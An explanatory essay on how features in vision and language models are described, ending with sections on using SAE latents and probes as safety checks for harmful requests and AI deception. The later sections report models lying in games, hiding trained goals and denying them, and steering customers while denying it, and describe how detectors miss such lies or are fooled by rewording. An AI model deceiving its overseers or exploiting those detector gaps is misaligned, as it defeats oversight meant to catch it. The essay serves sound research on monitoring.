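Supporters of the set view can accept all this, because few of them promise a complete list. Even Cadena and colleagues, who aim to map the set "as exhaustively as possible", use six images. Their stronger argument is that even a small sample corrects mistakes that come from looking at a single optimum. If someone describes a unit as needing red, one green image that strongly activates it refutes the description, however many other images remain unfound. A sample can also show which parts of an image to disregard. Judging examples by eye, Tausani and colleagues found that for units in the middle of a network, one region often stayed the same across the images while the surroundings changed, which made it easier to see what the unit responded to.

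This reply succeeds against the view that one preferred input is enough. But a sample gives much better evidence that a unit tolerates something than that it tolerates nothing else. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample metamers evenly, and the other searches don't guarantee even sampling either.

Researchers who claim to have described the full set should therefore first specify which inputs they mean, such as photographs with a given contrast, along with the threshold and the measure of difference. They could then collect strongly activating inputs from a source that the search didn't use and count how many fit the description. If all n of them fit, and they are an independent random sample, the share the description misses is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% for 300 inputs and roughly 14% for 20. Ding and colleagues came closest to such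 a test when they screened natural patches, but most of their neurons had 20 or fewer patches above the threshold.

The description should also exclude inputs that don't activate the unit, especially ones that look similar to inputs that do. Searches with another generator or another measure of difference should stop producing new kinds of image. If they keep producing them, the set is larger than the sample suggests, even if every image in the sample belongs to it.

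A description in words should get the same prediction test as a preferred input, including borderline images. Recognizing the object is easier than predicting what activates the unit. The 25 people in the Stretch-and-Squeeze experiment could name a cup without knowing which pictures of cups, or what else, would activate the unit.

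## Whether the descriptions work for language-model features

An image can change by arbitrarily small amounts because the brightness of each pixel is a number. Text consists of discrete tokens, and no token lies halfway between "dog" and "cat". Researchers can move smoothly through a set of equally activating images by sliding the stripes of a Gabor patch, but they have to jump from one equally activating text to another. To test an invariance in text, they must first decide which texts count as similar.

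### A flat boundary and an unknown set of texts

A basic SAE latent, max(0, w · h + c), depends on only one direction in the model's internal state h. The states that give it a positive activation v are those for which

w · h = v − c,

which is a hyperplane, a flat surface at right angles to w. The states that leave it inactive fill everything on one side of the boundary w · h = −c.

Finding the texts that produce a state on the active side is much harder, because the only general way to tell whether a text does so is to run the model on it. Gemma 2, the model in several of the studies below, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible texts of ten tokens.

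In some SAEs the geometry is more complicated. A TopK SAE computes a score w · h + c for every latent, keeps the k latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A latent can become inactive even if its own score hasn't changed, because other latents' scores have risen above it. The boundary of the region where it is active consists of many flat pieces, and their positions depend on the other latents' weights.

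### Searching for a preferred text

Activation maximization needs a gradient, and representing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 makes it possible to compute a gradient for text. The gradient estimates how much the activation would rise if another token replaced the current one. The estimate assumes a small change, but replacing a token is a large one, so the search tests a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best. Researchers first used this method to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapted it to features and added a reward for fluent text.

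Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined how well such searches work on latents from Gemma 2 2B. The gradient was a poor guide to which tokens would raise the activation. Among the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely than the others to raise the activation, although they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Repeated searches from the same starting text also ended at quite different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation found in a large dataset.

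Their own method first builds several texts from tokens that the model considers likely, then improves them in separate groups so that the search doesn't end with minor variations on one text. It reached a higher activation than the older gradient method on 70.4% of 486 latents. Three people, one of them from the team, also rated its texts as clearer on 60 latents. Adding a reward for fluency to the older method made no significant difference to the ratings.

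The raters saw each optimized text alongside the latent's top dataset passages and an explanation of the latent. Their ratings therefore measure whether the text matches a known pattern, not whether someone could have learned the pattern from the text. The search can still add to the dataset passages, and the rating scale had a separate grade for texts that show the right pattern in a form those passages lack, such as another language.

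### How researchers describe latents now

To describe a latent, researchers usually run the model over a large collection of text, take the passages that activate the latent most, and have a language model summarize what they share. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a refinement that deletes words from each passage as long as at least half the activation remains. This is in effect a small test of invariance, because it shows which words the latent can activate without.

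Many pipelines also sample passages from different parts of the activation range, such as each tenth of it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses sampling to describe features with several unrelated meanings. It takes passages at several high percentiles of activation, groups them by meaning, and labels each group separately. The separate labels come closer to describing a set than a single summary does. But the user chooses the number of groups in advance, and the method samples only high activations.

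To score an explanation, researchers give it to another language model, which predicts whether the latent is active on a new passage or, in some tests, on a highlighted word. A good score shows that the explanation separates active passages from inactive ones, but the inactive passages are usually chosen more or less at random. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about watermelons, and a latent is active on 50 of them and on no other passages. Its specificity, the share of active passages that contain the concept, is 100%, but its sensitivity, the share of passages with the concept that activate it, is only 5%. "Watermelons" would still score almost perfectly as an explanation, because few random passages mention watermelons.

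### The dispute over weak activations

Explanations usually fit a latent's strongest activations best. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four latents, they had another model rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the proposed description. The strongest activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations included references to similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments.

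Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why weaker activations fit a feature's description less well. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong. They also expect very weak activations to mean little. Setting these to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE much worse at reconstructing the model's state, and the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

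As with neurons, though, weak activations are more common than strong ones and can matter in total. If a latent has an activation of 10 on 20 tokens and 1 on 1,000 tokens, the weak activations make up 83% of the sum. Later layers may also add several latents together. Someone who understands those latents only at high activations can't explain the result when all of them are weakly active.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested whether weak activations follow a pattern that people can recognize. For 105 latents from a small language model, they themselves tried to pick out the one passage that didn't activate the latent from among four that activated it at a similar strength. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points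 lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the clearest latents, it stayed above 75% at every activation strength.

In another version, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength, and a language model had to find it. When one very weakly activating passage was placed among four of the strongest, the model found it 51% of the time. It found a strongly activating passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. This may be because the strongest passages share a narrow theme, so a weak one stands out, while weak passages vary so much that a strong one looks like the most typical of the group.

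These results are evidence against dismissing weak activations as noise, and they suggest that a description based on the top passages is too narrow for many latents. Participants in a study by Zimmermann and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs whose activations were just below the top of a vision unit's range.

### New texts that resemble the old ones

Weak activations show where a description is too narrow. To find out where it is too broad, researchers need texts that fit the description but leave the latent inactive. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias.

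In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the sensitivity of latents without using descriptions. For each latent, they collected 15 passages, ten that activated it most and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each passage ran from ten tokens before the activating token to ten tokens after it. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts meant to keep what the passages had in common and vary only where they varied. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The researchers think such descriptions are sometimes too general.

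One study sampled 10,000 of the about one million latents in a sparse autoencoder that reads the state of Gemma 2 2B after layer 12. It tested the 2,061 that passed two filters, and most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 latents may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would still score 50% or lower. Almost none would score 20% or lower, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 that did.

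The language model might also have written poor imitations. To check, human judges compared 102 texts with a latent's activating passages, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the passages, compared with 83% of 24 real activating passages. They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated.

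A latent may follow a narrower rule than people can see, in which case the new texts lacked something it responds to. The description would still be inaccurate, since anyone who predicts the latent's activity from the same passages will make the same mistakes. Some failures may also be due to limited context, because about 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the latent. Failures were more common in these texts, although most of them did activate it.

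Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from 92–94% for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 85–87% for those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents were active, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested.

### Latents that need more context

The results cover only latents that passed two filters. Tian and colleagues first excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens of text. They then shortened the passages to about 21 tokens and excluded any latent that was inactive on more than a tenth of its own, so a latent with 15 passages was excluded if it was inactive on two of them. This second filter removed 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million.

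The filter was reasonable, because without it a failure might only reflect missing context. But it also shows that many latents depend on text outside the short snippets often used to interpret them. For example, a latent whose snippets all contain strings of DNA letters would look like a DNA detector, but it might be active only when a heading much earlier in the document names a particular species. A reader would discover this only by looking at longer passages.

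The high averages therefore apply to the latents that are easiest to test. In the sample of 10,000, 1,265 latents (13%) passed both filters, had an explanation score of at least 0.9 and were active on more than half of the new texts. Most of the others went untested, and some may have good descriptions.

### Feature absorption

One well-understood cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named in *A is for Absorption*. They found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to detect tokens starting with "S". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short". Instead, a second latent specific to "short" was active and also supplied the information about the first letter. They trace absorption to training SAEs to use few latents.

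Let p be the direction in the model's state for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and both of length 1. Whenever the word "short" appears, both directions are present, so the state contains p + c. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct this sum, which gives a total of 2 under a common penalty that adds up the activations. If the "short" latent instead contributes the combined direction (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct the sum exactly on its own with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

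For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must stay inactive on "short". The weights w = p − c achieve that, since

w · p = 1 and w · (p + c) = 0.

The latent responds normally to other words that start with "S" but does not respond to "short". So c has become a suppressive pattern, like those Karantzas and colleagues found in visual neurons. It is just as hard to detect from the inputs that activate the latent, because they all fit the description "starts with S".

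Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small simulation in which one feature was present in 25% of inputs and a more specific one in 5%, always together with the first. After training, the general latent was active only when the general feature was present without the specific one, so its specificity was perfect but its sensitivity was 80%. In the language model, they confirmed that the "short" latent had come to represent the fact that the word starts with S. Removing this latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once they had taken out its "starts with S" component.

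Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes its place. All these measurements concern first letters, so absorption may be more or less common for other concepts.

Making the SAE smaller is not a cure. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes related features together. In a simulation with a single latent for a general feature and a more specific one, the latent's direction was a blend of the two. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when it pays to merge a whole family, such as fruits, into one direction. Suppose that k members of the family are present, that each differs from the shared direction by a remainder of size α, and that every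 active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λk, while a single one costs λ plus an error of α²k, so merging is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The structure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a small model, Pythia-160m, followed the predicted order. On word families that Zhang had held out for testing, the partial correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another.

### Paraphrases, adjectives and other languages

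Paraphrasing is perhaps the closest thing in text to changing phase, because it changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. The table gives their results for latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. It also lists the number of latents and k, the number the SAE keeps per input.

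| Model | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.0% (3,072 latents, k = 32) | 58.5% (12,288 latents, k = 128) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.7% (6,144 latents, k = 32) | 92.9% (24,576 latents, k = 128) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.2% (16,384 latents, k = 64) | 64.7% (65,536 latents, k = 64) |

On a larger set of 1,712 pairs of texts, the figure for the larger GPT-2 SAE was only 46.7%. On the original pairs, the figure was 95.6% for latents in the same SAE that are active on at least half of all inputs. Such latents would often be active on an unrelated text too, so this result is weaker than it looks.

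Most of the losses occurred near the cut-off for the top k. In the larger GPT-2 SAE, Huang and colleagues sorted active latents by how far their score exceeded this cut-off. Of those closest to it, 94.1% became inactive after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. This supports part of the case for concentrating on strong activations, which are much more stable. They then added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their competitors on a paraphrase. This raised the 46.7% to 55.5%, so the SAE's training accounts for some of the instability.

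Huang and colleagues disagree with Tian and colleagues about what lowers sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues varied the two settings separately, increasing k (the number of latents active at once) from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while the total number of latents had little effect. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with the total number of latents and rose when more were active at once. The two studies' methods differ in several ways. In particular, Huang and colleagues averaged the model's state over a whole text before applying the SAE, whereas researchers normally apply it to each token. Until someone runs both tests on the same SAEs, it isn't clear which setting lowers sensitivity.

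Adding a word can matter as much as rephrasing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding the adjective typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share rose with more adjectives. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses.

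Not all of these losses are failures, since a latent for "noun right after an article" should become inactive when an adjective separates the two. Bolik and colleagues counted all the latents active on the noun, not just those that people would describe as "shovel". The lost latents had slightly lower explanation scores than the ones that stayed. The experiment is better evidence that the set of active latents as a whole is unstable than that any particular description is wrong.

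The evidence on other languages is encouraging but thin. Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents each time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. They also tested a "code error" latent by hand. It was active on a misspelled variable in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, and a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. These invariances are impressive, but the team chose the bridge latent for its clear interpretation, so it is weak evidence about a typical latent.

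### Which view fits best

The preferred-input view works better here than one might have expected. Among latents that pass the filters, new texts modelled mostly on a latent's top passages activate it 85% to 94% of the time on average, so those passages are usually a fair guide to similar texts. But they don't reveal the exceptions, because the top passages of an absorbed latent look the same as those of a reliable one.

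The small-subspace view describes the model's state, not the texts, but it may help detect absorption. In the example above, the "starts with S" latent reads p − c but adds p to the rebuilt state. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches, although they can have other causes.

The evidence most favours describing a latent by the set of texts that activate it, provided that the description also covers similar texts that don't. For the "starts with S" latent, knowing that "short" doesn't activate it is more informative than seeing another hundred words that do. Tian and colleagues propose using their generated texts to study the boundary between inputs that activate a latent and inputs that don't. The quality of such a sample depends on who or what writes the texts.

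A feature's effects on the output are a separate question from what activates it, and few of these experiments test descriptions of those effects. In one case, however, looking at effects was essential. Testing different inputs showed that the "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short", but only removing other latents showed which one had taken over its role. When an SAE spreads a concept over several latents like this, even a perfect description of one of them won't tell us when the model is using the concept.

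## What each description misses when a feature serves as a safety check

Suppose a company checks every request to its language model with one SAE latent, which its researchers have labelled "harmful request". A person reviews any request x for which the latent's activation f(x) reaches a threshold t. The latent doesn't define harm, so the company also needs its own definition. Let o(x) be 1 if x is harmful by that definition and 0 otherwise.

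The check can then make three kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless request that activates the latent: o(x) = 0 but f(x) ≥ t. A miss is a harmful request that doesn't: o(x) = 1 but f(x) < t. An ignored difference is a pair of requests with the same activation, only one of which is harmful:

f(x) = f(x′) but o(x) ≠ o(x′).

The company can trade misses for false alarms by moving the threshold t. But this doesn't help when the feature has the same value for a harmless request and a harmful one. Both requests fall on the same side of t wherever it is set, so the check either flags the harmless one or misses the harmful one.

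### Which errors each description can reveal

The table shows which errors a reviewer could find from each description of the latent, assuming the reviewer can correctly judge any single request.

| Description | False alarms | Misses | Ignored differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred input | Only if that input is itself harmless | None | None |
| Small subspace | None without running texts through the model | Hints only | All, but as changes to the model's state, not as texts |
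| Equally activating inputs, sampled | Those in the sample | None | Those where the sample contains both requests |
| Equally activating inputs, complete | All | All, among the inputs left out | All |
| Effects on the output | None | None | None |

A preferred input can expose a badly wrong label, such as when the text that most activates the "harmful request" latent is a cake recipe. But if that text is plainly harmful, the reviewer learns only that the latent responds to that one request.

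The subspace view identifies exactly which changes in the model's internal state the latent ignores, but the reviewer has to run the model on requests to find out which ones differ only in those ways. The reviewer can still find hints in the weights about inputs the latent misses, as in feature absorption, where a negative weight kept the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short".

The latent's effects on the output don't show which requests activate it. These effects matter if the company wants to prevent harmful answers by changing the latent's activation, but they matter less if it uses the latent as an alarm, because a latent can be a good alarm even if the model never uses it.

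With the complete set of activating inputs, a reviewer could find every miss, because any harmful request outside the set is a miss. The set would have to include every input down to the alarm threshold. A near-peak set that stops at, say, 85% of the maximum leaves out many requests that would trigger the alarm. The reviewer would also need the definition o(x) to identify the harmful requests outside the set, because the inputs there include almost everything anyone could type.

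Nobody has the complete set of inputs that activate a language-model latent, only samples of it. Every input in a sample activates the latent, so even a large sample contains no misses, which are harmful requests that fail to activate it. To find misses, researchers have to define harmful requests without looking at the latent, collect examples that fit the definition, and run them through the model. If they write the definition after reading the activating texts, they may fit it to whatever the latent detects. For example, a latent that responds only to requests about weapons would fit the definition "weapons request" perfectly, but the company would still have no check on requests about fraud.

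### A latent with flawless examples

Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the latent is active on 500 of those and on nothing else. Anyone who looks through its activating examples, from strongest to weakest, will find only harmful requests. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is 50%, so the check misses 500 harmful requests.

Reading requests that didn't activate the latent is a slow way to discover this, because only about one in 2,000 of them is harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of finding a miss, and would have to read about 6,000 for a 95% chance. Testing the latent on harmful requests from an independent source is much more efficient. With just five, there is a 97% chance that at least one fails to activate the latent, and 100 would be enough to estimate the sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points.

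These figures depend on the independent requests resembling the ones real users send. If the independent requests are blunter or cover fewer subjects, the measured sensitivity may be far too high. Tian and colleagues also use a "harmful request" feature to explain why the texts that activate a feature can't show what it fails to detect. They found real latents with good explanation scores and low sensitivity, though they didn't test safety features in particular.

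### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test comparing SAE latents with a linear probe as detectors of harmful intent. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. It has nearly the same form as a latent, but researchers fit its weights to examples labelled harmful or harmless, while an SAE learns its weights without labels.

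The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections. Both sets included harmless prompts that looked harmful and harmful ones that didn't. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a few interpretable latents would be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

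Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the state did only 0.002 worse than the original probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. The team also considered that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it.

The latents did help the team find a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this difference and others like it, which probably helped the probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's value.

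Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found no consistent advantage for SAEs over simple baselines, and they could find dataset flaws without SAEs too. *Position* (2025) argues that such negative results concern concepts researchers specified in advance, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought of. This is a fair defence of SAEs, but it doesn't cover a check for harmful requests, which starts from a specified concept.

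A probe's near-perfect score doesn't guarantee that it detects harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal states of models from three families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. On two unfamiliar collections made up entirely of harmful requests, they detected between 0% and 43% of the requests.

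Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and left the rest unchanged, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of the new requests harmful. In those cases they ignored the only difference between the two requests, even though it determined whether the request was harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests, the classifiers accepted 83% to 100% of them, which suggests that the classifiers had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. The classifiers also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

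The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. The DeepMind team removed superficial differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and their training data included harmless prompts that looked harmful. A probe trained on such data can't do well by relying on phrasing alone. The studies also used different layers of different models, and AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, while accuracy does. Someone would have to run both sets of detectors on the same prompts to separate these explanations.

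### Detecting deception

Deception is harder to test for than harmful intent, because a false statement is not a lie if the model believes it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. In the notation above, the difficulty is with o(x) as much as with f(x).

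DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, avoided part of this problem by using a game in which a player can win by lying about its assigned role. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In Gemma 2, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and the only related latent that was reliably active was labelled "secrecy in interactions". In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related latents up or down didn't stop the model from lying. The team calls these findings preliminary, and some models played only a few games. One likely explanation is that the labels describe texts about deception, and a latent that responds to stories of betrayal needn't respond when the model itself says something false.

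Probes trained on labelled lies have a similar problem when the kind of lie changes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested one linear probe on four kinds of lie by the same model. The table gives the probe's results at a fixed threshold.

| What the model lies about | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| What it is, for example human or AI | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.10 | 0.56 |
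| The answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.00 | 0.13 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that lies usually scored lower than honest answers, so no threshold would have made the probe work. The model's state did contain the information, though, since probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the state after a follow-up question, reached 0.82 to 1.00. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2, SAE latents and the model's full state gave similar results, which suggests that which lies are used for training matters more here than the choice between the two.

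Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, drew the same conclusion from ten datasets. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the team chose the probes by their scores on the test data.

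Part of the trouble comes from how researchers get their labels. Many train a probe by instructing a model to be honest in half the examples and deceptive in the other half. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the label then records the instruction and not the lie. If the model lies at rate d₀ under the honest instruction and d₁ under the deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share

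½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of the examples. With d₀ = 5% and d₁ = 95%, a probe that detects only the instruction will appear to detect lies 95% of the time. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related failure. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when the model had been told to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction.

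A safety check most needs to catch spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being asked to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed lies from truthful answers, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies. For the larger model, 122 of 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous, so a detector that missed all 122 could still catch 96% of the deceptive answers.

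In *Did you lie?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to make sure that their models believed the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour. Three detectors that don't read this reasoning had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but selecting answers by their reasoning favoured it. Cooney and colleagues also found that an influential earlier study had set its threshold incorrectly. Correcting it lowered the share of lies detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

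### The newest probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported the most encouraging results so far in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. They trained probes that read many tokens and several layers at once, and tested them on AI agents that had a normal task and a hidden one that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything beyond its task, with the answer already filled in, and used the probe to score the answer. The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of such tasks, slightly above the best language models that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when they ran out of training data.

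In another test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one of them had that goal. A monitor that reads only the text would miss this difference, because it must give identical denials the same score. With the written reasoning removed, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

In another of their tests, the probe's success depends on how a lie is defined. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials when enterprise customers asked about the goal, but only 2% when free users asked, which is no more than its false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. If so, the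 denial isn't a lie and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor checking for hidden goals would count nearly all of the denials to free users as misses.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have many ordinary misses, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and a company can use only thresholds with few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also say false positives may be an obstacle to using their probes in practice.

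### Excessive invariance

Image recognition researchers described the problem of ignored differences some years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) separates two faults in a classifier. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when nothing important has changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the object in the picture has changed. The paper's definitions use an "oracle", such as a human judge, to decide which changes are important. This oracle plays the same role as o(x).

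"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" presents images that look like quite different objects but give a network exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 of its classes. Model metamers, which are images made to match another image's activations across a whole layer, reveal the same failure to distinguish different images.

A classifier can ignore changes that alter the correct class and still pass every ordinary test. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with radius 1 and one with radius 10, and it adds up the squares of only the first 50 coordinates. On the inner sphere the sum is at most 1. On the outer sphere it averages 50 and, for a random point, practically never falls below 2. A cut-off at 2 therefore classifies random points almost perfectly. But any point on the inner sphere can be moved to the outer sphere by increasing the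 other 50 coordinates, which doesn't change the sum. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell these two spheres apart and found the same kind of fault, although its accuracy was 100%.

They trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. The classifiers of Wang and colleagues fit this account well. The phrasing of a request was enough to separate the training collections, so the classifiers could do well in training without learning what the request was for.

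Training a feature to miss fewer cases can make it ignore more differences that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, report that image classifiers trained to ignore small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to ignore small changes that did alter what the image showed. Similarly, training a latent to stay active when someone paraphrases a text could also keep it active when one decisive word changes. This is a reason to test for misses and ignored differences together.

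### Undesired invariances and tests of named changes

In the debate over whether activations reveal what a model actually uses, one participant asked how interpretability could detect that a model lacks a concept it ought to have. They considered describing each missing concept as an undesired invariance, a change of input that should alter the model's activations but doesn't. They rejected this idea because it seemed prohibitive to list every undesired invariance and specify how the activations should respond to each. They also expected trouble with the principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one. This is presumably because nobody can say what share of all possible changes a list covers without an arbitrary way of counting them.

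This objection holds against anyone who promises a complete list of invariances, but researchers can still test a particular invariance that someone has named. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" tests one, and comparing the same denial from two models tests another. For each, researchers can collect pairs of inputs that differ in the named way, decide from the definition how the detector should respond, and count the failures. If the pairs are a random sample, 300 without a failure would put the failure rate for pairs of that kind below about 1%, though this wouldn't show how the detector responds to changes that nobody named.

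Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that such testing is practical for a system in use. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like ordinary security work. They measured the rate of false alarms separately on four kinds of data and the rate of misses on five, including short prompts, long prompts and conversations with several turns. They kept four of these nine kinds out of training to see how the probes handled unfamiliar data. An existing design raised too many false alarms on long prompts, so they developed another. Google has since deployed probes based on this work, although Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against people who adapt their requests to the detector.

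Unsupervised features can help extend the list of changes worth testing. Nobody at DeepMind had planned to check whether question marks affected a detector of harmful intent until a latent gave them a reason to. They could then have tested the effect with a few hundred pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation.
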